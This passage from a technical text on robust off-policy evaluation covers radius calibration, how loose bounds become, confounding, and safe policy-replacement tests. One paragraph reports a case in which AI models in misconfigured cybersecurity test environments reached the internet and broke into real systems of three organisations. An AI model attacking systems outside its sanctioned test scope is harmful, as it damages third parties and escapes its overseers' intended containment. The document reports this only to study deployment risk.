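In machine learning, analysts usually choose a parameter by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data left out of training. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) shows what happens when analysts choose the amount of robustness this way. Its examples use a parameter $\delta$ that controls how easily the adversary can move away from the data. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives no robustness, and larger values give more.

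One example is a classifier fitted to records of 569 breast tumours. Across bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn with replacement from the original records, average performance was best at $\delta = 0.2$. It was only 1.1% better there than without robustness, but its variance was about 33% lower. In the other example, an investor chose among ten assets using 50 monthly observations, too few to give precise estimates. Average performance was best at $\delta = 0$, so the usual procedure would have chosen no robustness. Raising $\delta$ to 3 reduced the variance by 42% and average utility by only 0.07%.

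A small amount of robustness is almost the same as subtracting a multiple of the variance:

$$\text{worst-case reward} \approx \text{mean} - \frac{\delta}{2}\,\text{variance},$$

for a KL penalty. The ordinary solution already maximises the mean in the data, so a slight move away from it hardly changes the mean, while the variance can fall in direct proportion to the move. Gotoh and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the mean against the variance for different values of $\delta$ and choosing a point where a large reduction in variance costs little. They also criticise the habit of setting the radius by a conventional confidence level such as 95%, which gave very conservative portfolios in their example.

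This advice is sensible for training a policy, but neither the average nor the trade-off with variance can justify a radius for a certificate. Bootstrap samples come from the same logs, so the procedure measures only how performance varies between samples from one environment. If deployment brings in a new kind of patient, no bootstrap sample will contain one. Ordinary cross-validation has the same limitation, because the held-out records come from the same environment as the rest.

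When the policy is fixed, changing the radius doesn't change its decisions, so its average performance is the same at every radius and can't be used to choose one. An analyst could instead pick the radius whose bound comes closest to the average cost in held-out logs. With plenty of data, this would always select a radius of zero, since the held-out logs contain no shift.

Held-out data can help the analyst choose a radius if whole environments are left out instead of random records. With 20 sites, the analyst can leave out each site in turn, set the radius and the bound using the other 19, and check whether the bound is at least as high as the actual cost at the omitted site. If the bound is too low at four of the 20 sites, the radius is too small for a 95% claim about similar sites. Average performance is irrelevant to this check, because a bound that is too high leads to rejecting a good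 policy and one that is too low leads to accepting a dangerous one.

### Choosing the radius after seeing the result

Suppose an operator chooses a radius of 0.020 nats for the small bandit and computes the upper bound from 10,000 records. The bound is above 10%, so the policy fails. The operator then notices that the policy would pass at 0.013 nats, decides that 0.013 is a reasonable radius after all, and issues a certificate.

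The certificate's statistical claim is still correct, since 0.013 nats is a valid lower confidence bound on the break-even radius. But the operator has no reason to think that the deployment environment lies within that distance. Any policy whose upper bound is below the limit when no shift is assumed will pass at some small enough radius. If the operator always chooses such a radius, the robust calculation can never reject a policy that the ordinary one would have accepted.

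Reducing the radius can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the operator measured the distances to 19 past sites and set the original radius to the 18th smallest, 0.020 nats, and that the new radius, 0.013 nats, equals the 14th smallest. The chance that the next site lies outside the set is then 10% for the original radius and 30% for the new one. With another 5% for sampling error, the chance of certifying a policy that exceeds the limit could rise from 15% to 35%, while the stated confidence stays at 95%.

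Gotoh and colleagues describe an existing approach in which a decision maker sets a target and picks the most robust decision that still meets it. This is a reasonable way to compare policies, since the one that tolerates the largest shift may be the best choice. But the calculation produces the radius, so treating that radius as an assumption about the new environment makes the argument circular. Using the budget for lost value to certify a fixed policy can be circular in the same way. If the budget is the gap between the cost limit and the logged cost, the resulting radius is exactly the break-even radius, and the policy passes by construction.

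Changing the radius is the most obvious way to do this, but an operator can also switch from KL to Wasserstein distance, merge some categories of context, drop an unusual hospital from the list of past sites, or decide that the incident rates won't change after all. Each step may be defensible, so it is hard for others to tell whether the operator took it because of the evidence or because of the result. Similarly, someone who wants to block the policy can choose a large radius.

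Clinical trials usually address this problem by writing down the analysis beforehand, and that would work here too. Before computing the bound, the operator would record the radius, the distance measure, the parts of the environment that may change and the past sites used for comparison. New evidence, such as data from a twentieth hospital, can still justify changing the radius later, but the operator should then report both results and the reason for the change. An operator who has already seen the bound can still publish it for a range of radii, along with the break-even radius, and leave the judgement about the new site to someone who has no stake in whether the policy passes.

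## How quickly the bounds stop being informative

An operator who fixes the radius before seeing the result may get a bound too loose to show whether the limit would be met. In the small bandit, where the logged incident rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, the worst-case rate is 20% at a KL radius of 0.14 nats. That bound is uninformative for this decision, but it still rules out a rate of 30%, and it would be low enough to certify a limit of 25%. At 3 nats the worst-case rate is 100%. This bound is *vacuous*, because anyone could have stated it without the logs.

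The bound for the small bandit becomes uninformative at a radius of 0.021 nats, but becomes vacuous only at a radius about 140 times as large. Bounds deteriorate much faster when costs are rare, when episodes are long, or when an unrecorded factor persists from one decision to the next.

### Rare costs

At a KL radius of 0.1 nats, a logged incident rate of 5% can reach about 17%, and a logged rate of 0.1% can reach about 3.7%. The lower rate rises 37-fold and the higher one only 3.5-fold. For a small logged rate $p$, the worst-case rate $q$ is roughly the solution of

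$$q\left[\log\frac{q}{p} - 1\right] = \rho .$$

The logged rate appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large reduction in it hardly helps. If incidents happened once in a million decisions instead of once in a thousand, the worst-case rate would still be 1.2%. To meet a limit of 1% at this radius, the logged rate would have to be below about one in six million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 18 million records that match the target policy and contain no incidents.

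Other sets give different bounds when costs are rare. The table uses the radius for each set that turns a logged rate of 5% into a bound of exactly 10%, and applies that same radius to lower logged rates.

| Set and radius | Worst case from 0.1% | Worst case from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| KL, 0.021 nats | 1.3% | 0.30% |
| Chi-square, 0.053 | 0.83% | 0.023% |
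| Density ratio, 2 | 0.2% | 0.0002% |

With total variation, the bound is almost the same whether the logs show one incident in a thousand or one in a million. With a ratio set, the bound is the logged rate multiplied by $\Lambda$. If incident rates at comparable sites have never differed by more than a factor of three, $\Lambda = 3$ expresses that experience directly. A KL radius estimated from the mix of patients doesn't express it, because the adversary can use the whole radius to make rare incidents more likely, even if the measured difference in patients had nothing to do with incidents.

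### Long episodes

Suppose an episode lasts $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The policy and the immediate costs stay the same, but the next-state distribution for each state and action may change by up to $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance. Let $D_t$ be the largest change this can cause in expected cost over $t$ steps, from any starting state.

The change has two sources. Moving probability $\varepsilon$ between next states adds at most $\varepsilon(t-1)$, because the cost of the remaining $t-1$ steps lies between 0 and $t-1$. Even from the same next state, the remaining cost can differ by up to $D_{t-1}$. Therefore

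$$D_t \le \varepsilon(t-1) + D_{t-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because there are more steps at which something can go wrong, and because an early change affects more of the later steps. With discounting, the remaining cost is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the same argument gives

$$D \le \gamma\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + D\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

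Reinforcement learning researchers call this result the *simulation lemma* because it bounds how far a policy's value in an imperfect model can be from its value in the real system. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it adds 99 to the logged cost. The total cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative for any policy whose logged cost is 1 or more.

Much of that 99 comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the adversary move a fresh $\varepsilon$ of probability at every step, even after it has already moved most of the total. They instead follow the *overlap*, here meaning the probability that the two state distributions have in common. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of it survives each step, so after $t$ steps it is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected cost at that point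 can have risen by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding this up over the episode gives

$$D_H \le H - \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}.$$

The discounted version adds 49.7 instead of 99.

This bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a policy has zero cost in the logs, but in deployment the system enters a bad state with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The bad state never occurs in the logs, has a cost of 1 per step and lasts until the end of the episode. The expected cost then equals the overlap bound, which grows as follows when $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

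| Steps | Additive bound | Exact worst case | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The additive bound is accurate while $\varepsilon H$ is small, and Lobel and Parr show that no linear bound does better there. But the exact worst case also becomes uninformative as the horizon grows. At 1,000 steps it is more than a third of the maximum, even though the adversary controls only one transition in a thousand. An operator can avoid the lemma's looseness by computing the exact worst case with the robust Bellman recursion, but that worst case still grows with the horizon.

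Changes in the immediate cost loosen the bound far less than changes in the transitions. If each step's cost can rise by up to 0.01 while the transitions stay the same, the discounted total at $\gamma = 0.99$ rises by at most 1, because a higher cost at one step doesn't carry over to the next.

A ratio set can't include transitions that are missing from the log, so it gives the policy with the bad state a worst-case cost of zero at every horizon. It would certify a policy whose deployment cost is 4.8 over 100 steps. The bound stays at zero because the set can't include the failure, so someone comparing sets by how slowly their bounds deteriorate would choose the ratio set here.

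### Radii per step and radii per episode

The earlier 100-step example combines a rare cost with a long episode. Its logged incident rate is 4.9% per episode, close to the small bandit's 5%, and both have the same limit, so their break-even radii can be compared.

| Set | Break-even radius, small bandit | Break-even radius per step, 100-step episode |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2 | 2.1 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.00055 |
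| Chi-square | 0.053 | 0.00061 |
| KL | 0.021 nats | 0.00023 nats |

The last three radii are around ninety times smaller per step than in the small bandit. For KL divergence, this is because the divergence between two distributions of whole episodes is the sum of the divergences at the steps the system reaches. An episode in the break-even environment lasts about 95 steps on average, and $95 \times 0.00023$ is about 0.022 nats, nearly the same as in the small bandit. The policy is therefore no more fragile than in the bandit, and the radii are smaller because they are measured per step instead of per episode.

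Confusing distance per episode with distance per step can make a bound uninformative. If an operator measures a distance of 0.01 nats between sites from whole episodes but then allows 0.01 nats at every step, the incident probability per step can rise from 0.0005 to about 0.0062. The worst-case rate per episode is then 46%. The small bandit, with a radius of 0.01 nats for the whole decision, had a worst case of 8.4%.

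The ratio set hardly changes in this example because an incident requires only one unlikely transition. When a failure requires several unlikely transitions in a row, the factors of $\Lambda$ multiply, as they did for the dangerous state five transitions away.

### Hidden factors that persist

Logs can be misleading even if the environment never changes. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, study records in which an unrecorded variable influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. They assume that this variable can change the odds of choosing one action over another by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ at each decision. They illustrate the danger with a toy example that has no states and where the actions have no effect.

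Suppose half of all patients are frail, but nobody recorded which ones. Whatever the treatment, each frail patient has a cost of 1 and each sturdy patient has a cost of 0. With $\Gamma = 2$, doctors might give a drug that has no effect at 59% of visits by sturdy patients and 41% of visits by frail ones. A policy of always giving the drug has an expected cost of 0.5.

Off-policy evaluation has to estimate this cost from patients who happened to get the drug at every one of $T$ visits. Each visit makes a sturdy patient $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ times as likely as a frail one to remain in this group, so the logged cost is

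$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}} .$$

The logged cost is 41% after one visit, 3% after ten and 0.1% after twenty. With unlimited records of ten visits each, the operator would certify a 10% limit for a policy that costs 50%. Any valid bound that allows $\Gamma = 2$ at all ten visits must be at least 50% when the logged cost is 3%, because this example is consistent with the logs. A weaker influence only delays the problem. With $\Gamma = 1.2$, the logged cost falls to 1% after fifty visits.

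The growth is exponential because frailty persists from one visit to the next. If the hidden factor were redrawn independently at every visit, and the cost depended only on its value at the last one, the logged cost would be 41% regardless of the number of earlier visits.

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) uses this distinction to explain why Kallus and Zhou found useful bounds for endless episodes, while Namkoong and colleagues found them only when a single decision was affected. Kallus and Zhou made the memoryless assumption described earlier, which lets the analyst bound one transition at a time, but when the factor persists, the future depends on the whole history. Bruns-Smith gives earthquakes in oil fields as a shock that might be independent from quarter to quarter, and a patient's socio-economic status as a factor that rarely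 changes between hospital visits. He warns that the memoryless assumption is often unreasonable in medicine, where these methods have many applications.

Namkoong and colleagues get informative bounds by assuming that the unrecorded factor affects only one known decision. In their sepsis example, an undiagnosed heart condition may influence whether a patient receives antibiotics on arrival, but later decisions follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. They compared policies with and without antibiotics on arrival in a simulator where the true $\Gamma$ was 5. Their bounds separated the two policies up to $\Gamma = 5.6$. A simpler bound, which divides every positive reward by $\Gamma$ and multiplies every negative one by $\Gamma$, stopped separating them at $\Gamma = 1.75$.

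The simpler bound was weaker because it doesn't require the reweighted probabilities to add up to 1, so some of its pessimism came from environments that can't exist. A better calculation removed that pessimism without any new assumption about the patients. But the improved method still assumes that only one decision is affected, and estimation proved difficult beyond about ten steps, where too few logged episodes resemble the target policy.

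### A treatment policy tested at five radii

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast a policy's performance falls when the adversary is limited to plausible changes, using a simulator of metastatic prostate cancer. Drug-sensitive cancer cells compete with resistant ones, so pausing treatment at the right time can limit the growth of the resistant cells. Each month, for up to 65 months, a policy uses the level of a blood marker to decide whether to give the drug. The simulator's parameters come from the records of 32 patients.

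The researchers drew 32 versions of the disease, with different growth rates and strengths of competition. At radius $\rho$, an adversary picks the version in an expected fraction $\rho$ of months, and the version is picked at random in the others. The table gives the average number of months before the disease progressed in 1,000 simulated patients. The standard rule stops the drug when the marker falls to half its original level and restarts it when the marker returns to its original level. The robust policy was trained against an adversary with a radius of 0.5.

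| Radius | Ordinary learned policy | Robust learned policy | Standard rule | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 | 53.1 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 44.2 | 50.9 | 19.1 | 16.0 |
| 0.25 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The results fall gradually as the radius grows. If a hospital required an average of 36 months, the ordinary policy would pass at a radius of 0.25 and the robust one at 0.5. Even at a radius of 1, both learned policies average well above zero, so the results never become vacuous. The ranking of policies can also change with the radius. The standard rule beats continuous treatment up to a radius of 0.5 but does worse at 1.

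Limiting the adversary to 32 versions of the disease greatly weakens it. If it could instead cause progression outright in a tenth of months, even a policy that otherwise kept every patient stable would average only 9 months. With the limit, the ordinary policy averages 44 months at the same radius. A total variation set around a single version of the disease would be useless in this simulator, because this month's cell counts exactly determine next month's. Even the slightest change in the growth rate gives a different next state, so the total variation distance is 1. For the same reason, the simulator doesn't satisfy the conditions of one of the paper's theorems, whose proof uses the additive recursion above.

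These figures are not certificates. Xie and colleagues trained the adversary by trial and error, and they acknowledge that the true worst case may be lower than their estimate. The standard rule's improvement from 19.0 to 19.1 months is a sign of this, because a larger radius can't improve a true worst case. The experiment also ran in a simulator, not on logged data. The 32 versions of the disease allow for errors in parameters estimated from only 32 patients, but the spread of those versions doesn't come from a confidence interval, so the results have no stated confidence level.

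Because chance picks the version in all the other months, a patient whose disease always follows the least favourable version lies in the set only at a radius of 1. Even a seemingly large radius of 0.25 describes patients whose disease changes character from month to month, whereas the more likely problem is a patient who differs from the average throughout.

### Whether the worst case could happen

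A bound may be loose because it allows for worse changes than are likely to occur in practice. The worst case over a rectangular set requires every state to change in the direction that hurts this particular policy most. Goyal and Grand-Clement call allowing this "potentially very conservative" when transitions share common causes. The evidence discussed earlier also suggests that worst-case bounds are loose for ordinary, undirected change. Worst-case intervals were much wider than necessary in the replication projects, and random perturbations of Blanchet and colleagues' test data did far less harm than the worst case.

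But a loose bound may also accurately reflect what the operator doesn't know. In the example of the frail patients, an increase from 3% to 50% looks absurd until one knows how the doctors chose whom to treat. In the example of the bad state, the logs contain no information about how often the system will enter that state in deployment, so a method that returned a much smaller bound would have to assume the answer. Evidence from random changes is also little help to an operator who is mainly concerned about a concentrated change, such as a failed sensor or a change of supplier.

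The calculation that gives the bound also gives the environment that attains it, and someone who knows the system can check whether that environment is plausible. For the 37-fold rise in a rare incident, an engineer may know that the incident requires two independent parts to fail, and that neither failure rate could triple. The incident rate could then rise less than ninefold, which would justify using a smaller set of environments that excludes larger rises. If the engineer can't rule out the 37-fold rise, shrinking the set would tighten the bound only by leaving out an environment that could occur.

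Changing the system is sometimes an easier way to lower the worst-case cost than learning more about it. In the 100-step example with the permanent bad state, suppose the operator inspects the system every ten steps and repairs any fault. The adversary can then accumulate cost for at most ten steps before each repair. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the worst-case cost falls from 4.8 to about 0.45, provided the inspection works as well in deployment as the operator expects.

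## Changes outside the set, and tests on data from the deployment environment

The deployment environment may lie outside the uncertainty set because the operator underestimated how large a change would be. A large enough radius then makes the bound valid, but the bound may exceed the cost limit. Other changes lie outside the set however large the radius is, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

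### States the logs never reached

If a delivery robot has only worked in warehouses without ramps, its logs contain no record of what its policy does on a ramp. KL and ratio sets exclude ramps at every radius. A total variation set can include them, but the analyst has to supply the value of the cost on a ramp.

More data from the logged environment doesn't help either. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove this for a learner that can experiment freely in the training environment but never in the deployment environment. For some problems, any learner's total shortfall from the best robust policy over $K$ practice episodes of $H$ steps is at least proportional to $\rho HK$, where $\rho$ is the total variation radius, so the average shortfall per episode stays at least proportional to $\rho H$ however large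 $K$ is. They call this the *curse of support shift* and avoid it by assuming that some state has the lowest possible value, much like the fail state described earlier.

A milder version of the problem arises when training reaches some states only very rarely. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the mismatch by a *supremal visitation ratio* and shows that the amount of data a learner needs must grow with this ratio. If the ratio is unbounded, learning can become exponentially hard.

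Both results are about learning a policy, but an analyst estimating the cost of a fixed policy lacks the same records. Test runs that start in the missing states would help, as they do for states that are rare in the logs. Suppose a share $u$ of deployment episodes enters a new state, and the other episodes still have an incident rate of 5%. If the analyst counts every episode that enters the new state as an incident, the policy stays within the 10% limit only when $u$ is at most 5.3%. If test runs started in the new state show that at most 30% of such episodes end in an incident, $u$ can be as high as 20%.

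*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, provides a recent example, though the comparison with uncertainty sets is not Anthropic's. It reports that the company's models were attacking fictional targets in test environments that should have had no internet access. A misconfiguration left the access open, and in six runs the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The misconfiguration changed which states a model could reach, rather than how likely the known states were. Records of properly sealed runs would contain no real company's server, and reweighting them could not add one, so a larger radius for the uncertainty set would not have helped. Checking the network connections beforehand might have prevented the break-ins.

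### A covariate that changes its meaning

Suppose a new hospital's software labels every case "easy" unless staff change the label. Hard cases make up 40% of cases, but staff correct the label for only a quarter of them. The records then show 10% hard cases, as in the logs, while the overall incident rate is 11%. Among cases labelled easy, the rate has risen from 3% to 9.7%.

A set that allows only the mix of labels to change excludes this environment at every radius. A joint KL set includes it at a radius of 0.044 nats, but the worst-case rate over that set is 12.6%, so the policy fails certification. Using the joint set prevents a false certificate, but it doesn't show whether the policy would be safe at any particular hospital. Useful new data is easy to collect here. If staff relabel a sample of cases using the old definition, the analyst can see the 40% share before the policy runs.

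Relabelling is impossible when nobody knows which hidden factor matters. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, argue that more training data can't solve this problem. Suppose two environments look the same in some state, but action A is better by $\delta$ in one and action B is better by $\delta$ in the other. A policy that can't tell them apart and takes A with probability $p$ loses at least $(1-p)\delta$ in the first and $p\delta$ in the second, so it loses at least $\delta/2$ in one of them. Their method acts cautiously at first, infers the hidden factor from the transitions it observes, and takes more risk as the estimate improves. It therefore gets evidence about the new environment only after the policy has started to run there.

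### An environment that reacts to the policy

If an insurer stops checking small claims, people may file more false ones. The deployment environment then depends on the target policy, whereas the logs record how people responded to the behaviour policy. A fresh sample of contexts from the deployment site can't show the reaction either, because the target policy isn't running yet.

Reactions within an episode are the easier kind to handle. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes adversaries that remember the whole history from those that respond only to the current state. If the policy is fixed and uses only the current state, and the set is rectangular, memory doesn't raise the worst-case cost, because the adversary's problem is an ordinary decision process. The robust Bellman recursion therefore covers an adversary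 that reacts during the episode, as long as every reaction stays within the radius.

A slow reaction across many episodes is harder to bound. An operator may be able to estimate a radius from past changes of policy, but not from differences between sites that all kept the old policy. A small pilot can also understate the incident rate at full scale. Suppose running the policy on all cases would raise the share of hard cases from 10% to 40%, and the reaction is proportional to the share of cases the policy handles. In a pilot on 2% of cases, the hard share rises only to 10.6% and the incident rate is 5.1%. At full scale the incident rate is 11%. An operator who expands in stages would see the hard share rise to 16% when the policy handles a fifth of cases and 25% when it handles half, and could stop before reaching the limit. This works only if the reaction is quick enough to appear at each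 stage.

### Drift after certification

A certificate that is correct at deployment can become wrong later. If the share of hard cases in the small bandit rises by three percentage points a year and nothing else changes, the policy reaches its limit after a little over eight years. If both incident rates also rise by 5% a year, it reaches the limit in less than five years. A certificate with a larger radius holds for longer, and someone who can bound the speed of the drift can use the radius to calculate how long the certificate is guaranteed to hold. Without such a bound, the operator has to keep collecting data.

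Once the policy is running, its costs are the best data, but they arrive late. If the incident rate jumps from 5% to 11%, a few hundred decisions are usually enough to detect a change, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 10% takes about 2,650 decisions, and by then there have been about 290 incidents. Checking the costs repeatedly also raises the chance of error, just as testing many candidate policies does.

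### Testing a new policy on an old policy's records

An operator who already has a safe policy running in the deployment environment can use its records to evaluate a replacement. Because the data come from the deployment environment, ordinary off-policy evaluation is enough. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) builds on this idea with Dejavu, a procedure for replacing a policy repeatedly. Dejavu trains candidate policies in a simulator but doesn't use the simulator's cost estimates to test them. A poor simulator therefore wastes data on candidates that fail, but doesn't make the test less reliable.

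Each test has four steps:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy, and then freeze it.
2. Run the current policy in deployment and record episodes of $H$ steps.
3. Weight the costs in each episode to estimate what the candidate would have cost.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average and accept the candidate if the bound, plus an allowance for costs after step $H$, is at most $\ell$.

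The weighted cost of an episode is

$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(w_t, w_{\max})\,c_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{i\le t}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

This is *per-decision* importance weighting, in which a cost's weight depends only on the actions taken up to that step, since later actions can't have influenced it. The cap $w_{\max}$ keeps one episode from dominating the average and gives $X$ a known maximum, which the confidence bound requires.

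The bound comes from a *betting confidence sequence*. Let $Y$ be $X$ divided by its largest possible value, and let $m$ be the limit, less the allowance for later costs, divided by the same value. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that $Y$ will be below $m$. Each episode multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda(m-Y)$, where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the episode. If the true mean of $Y$ is $m$ or higher, the game is fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If it does, the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the cost is above the limit.

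Suppose we could observe the small bandit's target policy directly. With a stake of 0.556, each decision without an incident raises the capital by 5.6% and each incident halves it. If the true incident rate were 10%, the expected capital would stay at 1. At the actual rate of 5%, the capital takes about 180 decisions on average to reach 20, the level for 95% confidence. If only one record in five matches the target policy and gets a weight of 5, this takes about 960 records, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000. The comparison somewhat favors betting, because the best stake depends on the unknown rate and Dejavu has to estimate it from earlier episodes. But the guarantee holds at every sample size, so the analyst can check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

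### An error budget for all future deployments

Dejavu caps the probability that *any* policy it ever deploys exceeds the cost limit. In the experiments the cap is 10%, split into 2.5% for the initial policy and 7.5% for all later tests combined. A simple schedule gives the first test half of the 7.5%, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are, but the tenth test is allowed an error probability of only 0.07% and would need far more data.

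Tangri and Calliess ease this problem in two ways. They fix the error levels for all candidates before collecting episodes, so after a rejection the next candidate can use the same episodes. After an acceptance, later tests can reuse the accepted test's error level. If the accepted policy is safe, the test made no false acceptance, so its error level is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors don't add to the probability of failure. During consecutive acceptances, the error level for each test approaches about 4.8% instead of zero.

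Reusing episodes is valid only if nobody trains or chooses a candidate using data or test results from the current policy. An operator breaks this condition by updating the simulator with last week's records and then testing a new candidate on the same records.

### Three simulated benchmarks

The researchers tested Dejavu on three control problems, using a second, altered simulation as the deployment environment. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target without entering hazard regions. IcyLake is a grid in which each visit to an icy tile incurs a cost of 1. The training simulators were deliberately optimistic. In IcyLake, for example, the success parameter was 0.50 in training and between 0.30 and 0.40 in deployment. Each experiment had 20 runs.

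| Benchmark | Cost limit | Deployment steps used, average | Retained weight | Largest possible bias from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | 9.57 of 10 million | 0.80 | about 20 |
| PointGoal | 8 | 8.65 of 10 million | 0.92 | about 8 |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.80 of 1 million | 0.98 | about 1.3 |

Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu stayed within its overall error budget on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other two methods that stayed safe. One of those two, an earlier method with high-confidence tests, hardly improved on its initial policy. The other trained in simulation with a penalty that the researchers had to tune for each environment. A fourth method, which learned directly in deployment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%, since having no failures in 20 runs is compatible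 with a rate of up to 14%.

The retained weights averaged 0.80, which is a more serious concern. Without a cap, the weights average 1, so the cap removed a fifth of the weight. This makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is. The guarantee assumes that the cap never takes effect, and the experiments didn't satisfy that assumption.

The last column of the table applies the paper's bound on the bias, assuming the same retained weight at every step. On HalfCheetahVelocity the possible bias is four times the cost limit. The actual bias was probably much smaller, because the cap removes less weight in early steps, which count most under discounting, and because the bound uses the maximum cost wherever weight is missing. The measured costs of the deployed policies also suggest that the bias did little harm. But an operator without a simulator of the deployment environment couldn't measure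 those costs, and would have to add the bias bound to the test, which would then reject nearly everything.

Long episodes make the problem hard to avoid. If the candidate differs from the current policy by only 0.001 nats per step, a normal approximation gives a retained weight of about 0.71 by step 1,000 with the cap used here, $w_{\max} = e$. A higher cap retains more weight but widens the range of $X$, so the test needs more episodes. Even with the current cap, a first candidate on HalfCheetahVelocity with an average weighted cost of 3, well below the limit of 5, would need at least 1,060 episodes on average, more than the 1,024 the test allowed.

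### Which changes the test covers

Dejavu handles differences between the simulator and the deployment environment without anyone having to describe them. A change in a label's meaning does no harm, because both policies act on the label as it now is and the recorded costs are real. New states are covered if the current policy sometimes reaches them. If they can be reached only through actions the current policy never takes, their cost counts as zero, as with any unlogged action.

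The test doesn't cover an environment that reacts to the candidate, since the episodes show reactions to the current policy. It doesn't cover drift either. Tangri and Calliess assume independent episodes, a fixed distribution of starting states and fixed dynamics. They name changing dynamics as future work. The "lifetime" in the paper's title refers to an unlimited number of tests in an unchanging environment. If the drift is modest, an operator could put a small uncertainty set around the recent deployment data. Its radius would have to cover only the change since those episodes, not the whole difference between a simulator and reality.

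### Measuring the gap between a simulator and the system

An operator without a safe policy already in deployment might instead try to bound the simulator's error. Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma to show how this error affects how much data a test needs. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average total variation gap of 0.001 per step allows a cost difference of up to 9.9, which is more than any of the three limits. A certificate based on the simulator alone would therefore require an extremely accurate simulator.

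*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) measures the gap as a distance between predicted next states, so a small physical error counts as small. Its *simulation-gap function* gives, for each state and control input, an upper limit on the difference between a mathematical model's next state and the average next state in a detailed simulator. The method samples a dense grid of states, runs the simulator 1,000 times for each state and input, and fits a function that lies above all the observed gaps. A margin based on Lipschitz constants covers the states between grid points. The method then treats the gap as a disturbance that the controller must withstand.

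In a test with a small wheeled robot, an earlier controller that ignored the simulator's randomness collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point, and the new one collided in none. The stated guarantee of 95.95% is for the average trajectory, which is a weak form of safety, because the average can avoid two walls even if half the runs hit the left one and half hit the right one. The proof also bounds the sampling error for only one state and input at a time, so the 95.95% doesn't cover errors at all grid points simultaneously.

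This method needs a system that the operator can start in any state, many times, though it works without a safe policy in deployment. For the robot's three state variables, the stated grid spacing requires at least 4.9 million states. Repeating each of 441 inputs 1,000 times in every state takes more than two trillion simulated steps, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 8.7 hours of data collection. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of steps. Sangeerth and colleagues have so far compared a model only with a simulator, and they leave measurements on a real system to future work.

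Dejavu can be used only after someone has found a first safe policy for the real system. Computing its weights also requires the exact probability of each action under that policy, which can be recorded if the policy is a computer program. A hospital whose current policy is its doctors' judgement would have to estimate those probabilities, and the test's guarantee doesn't allow for errors in them.
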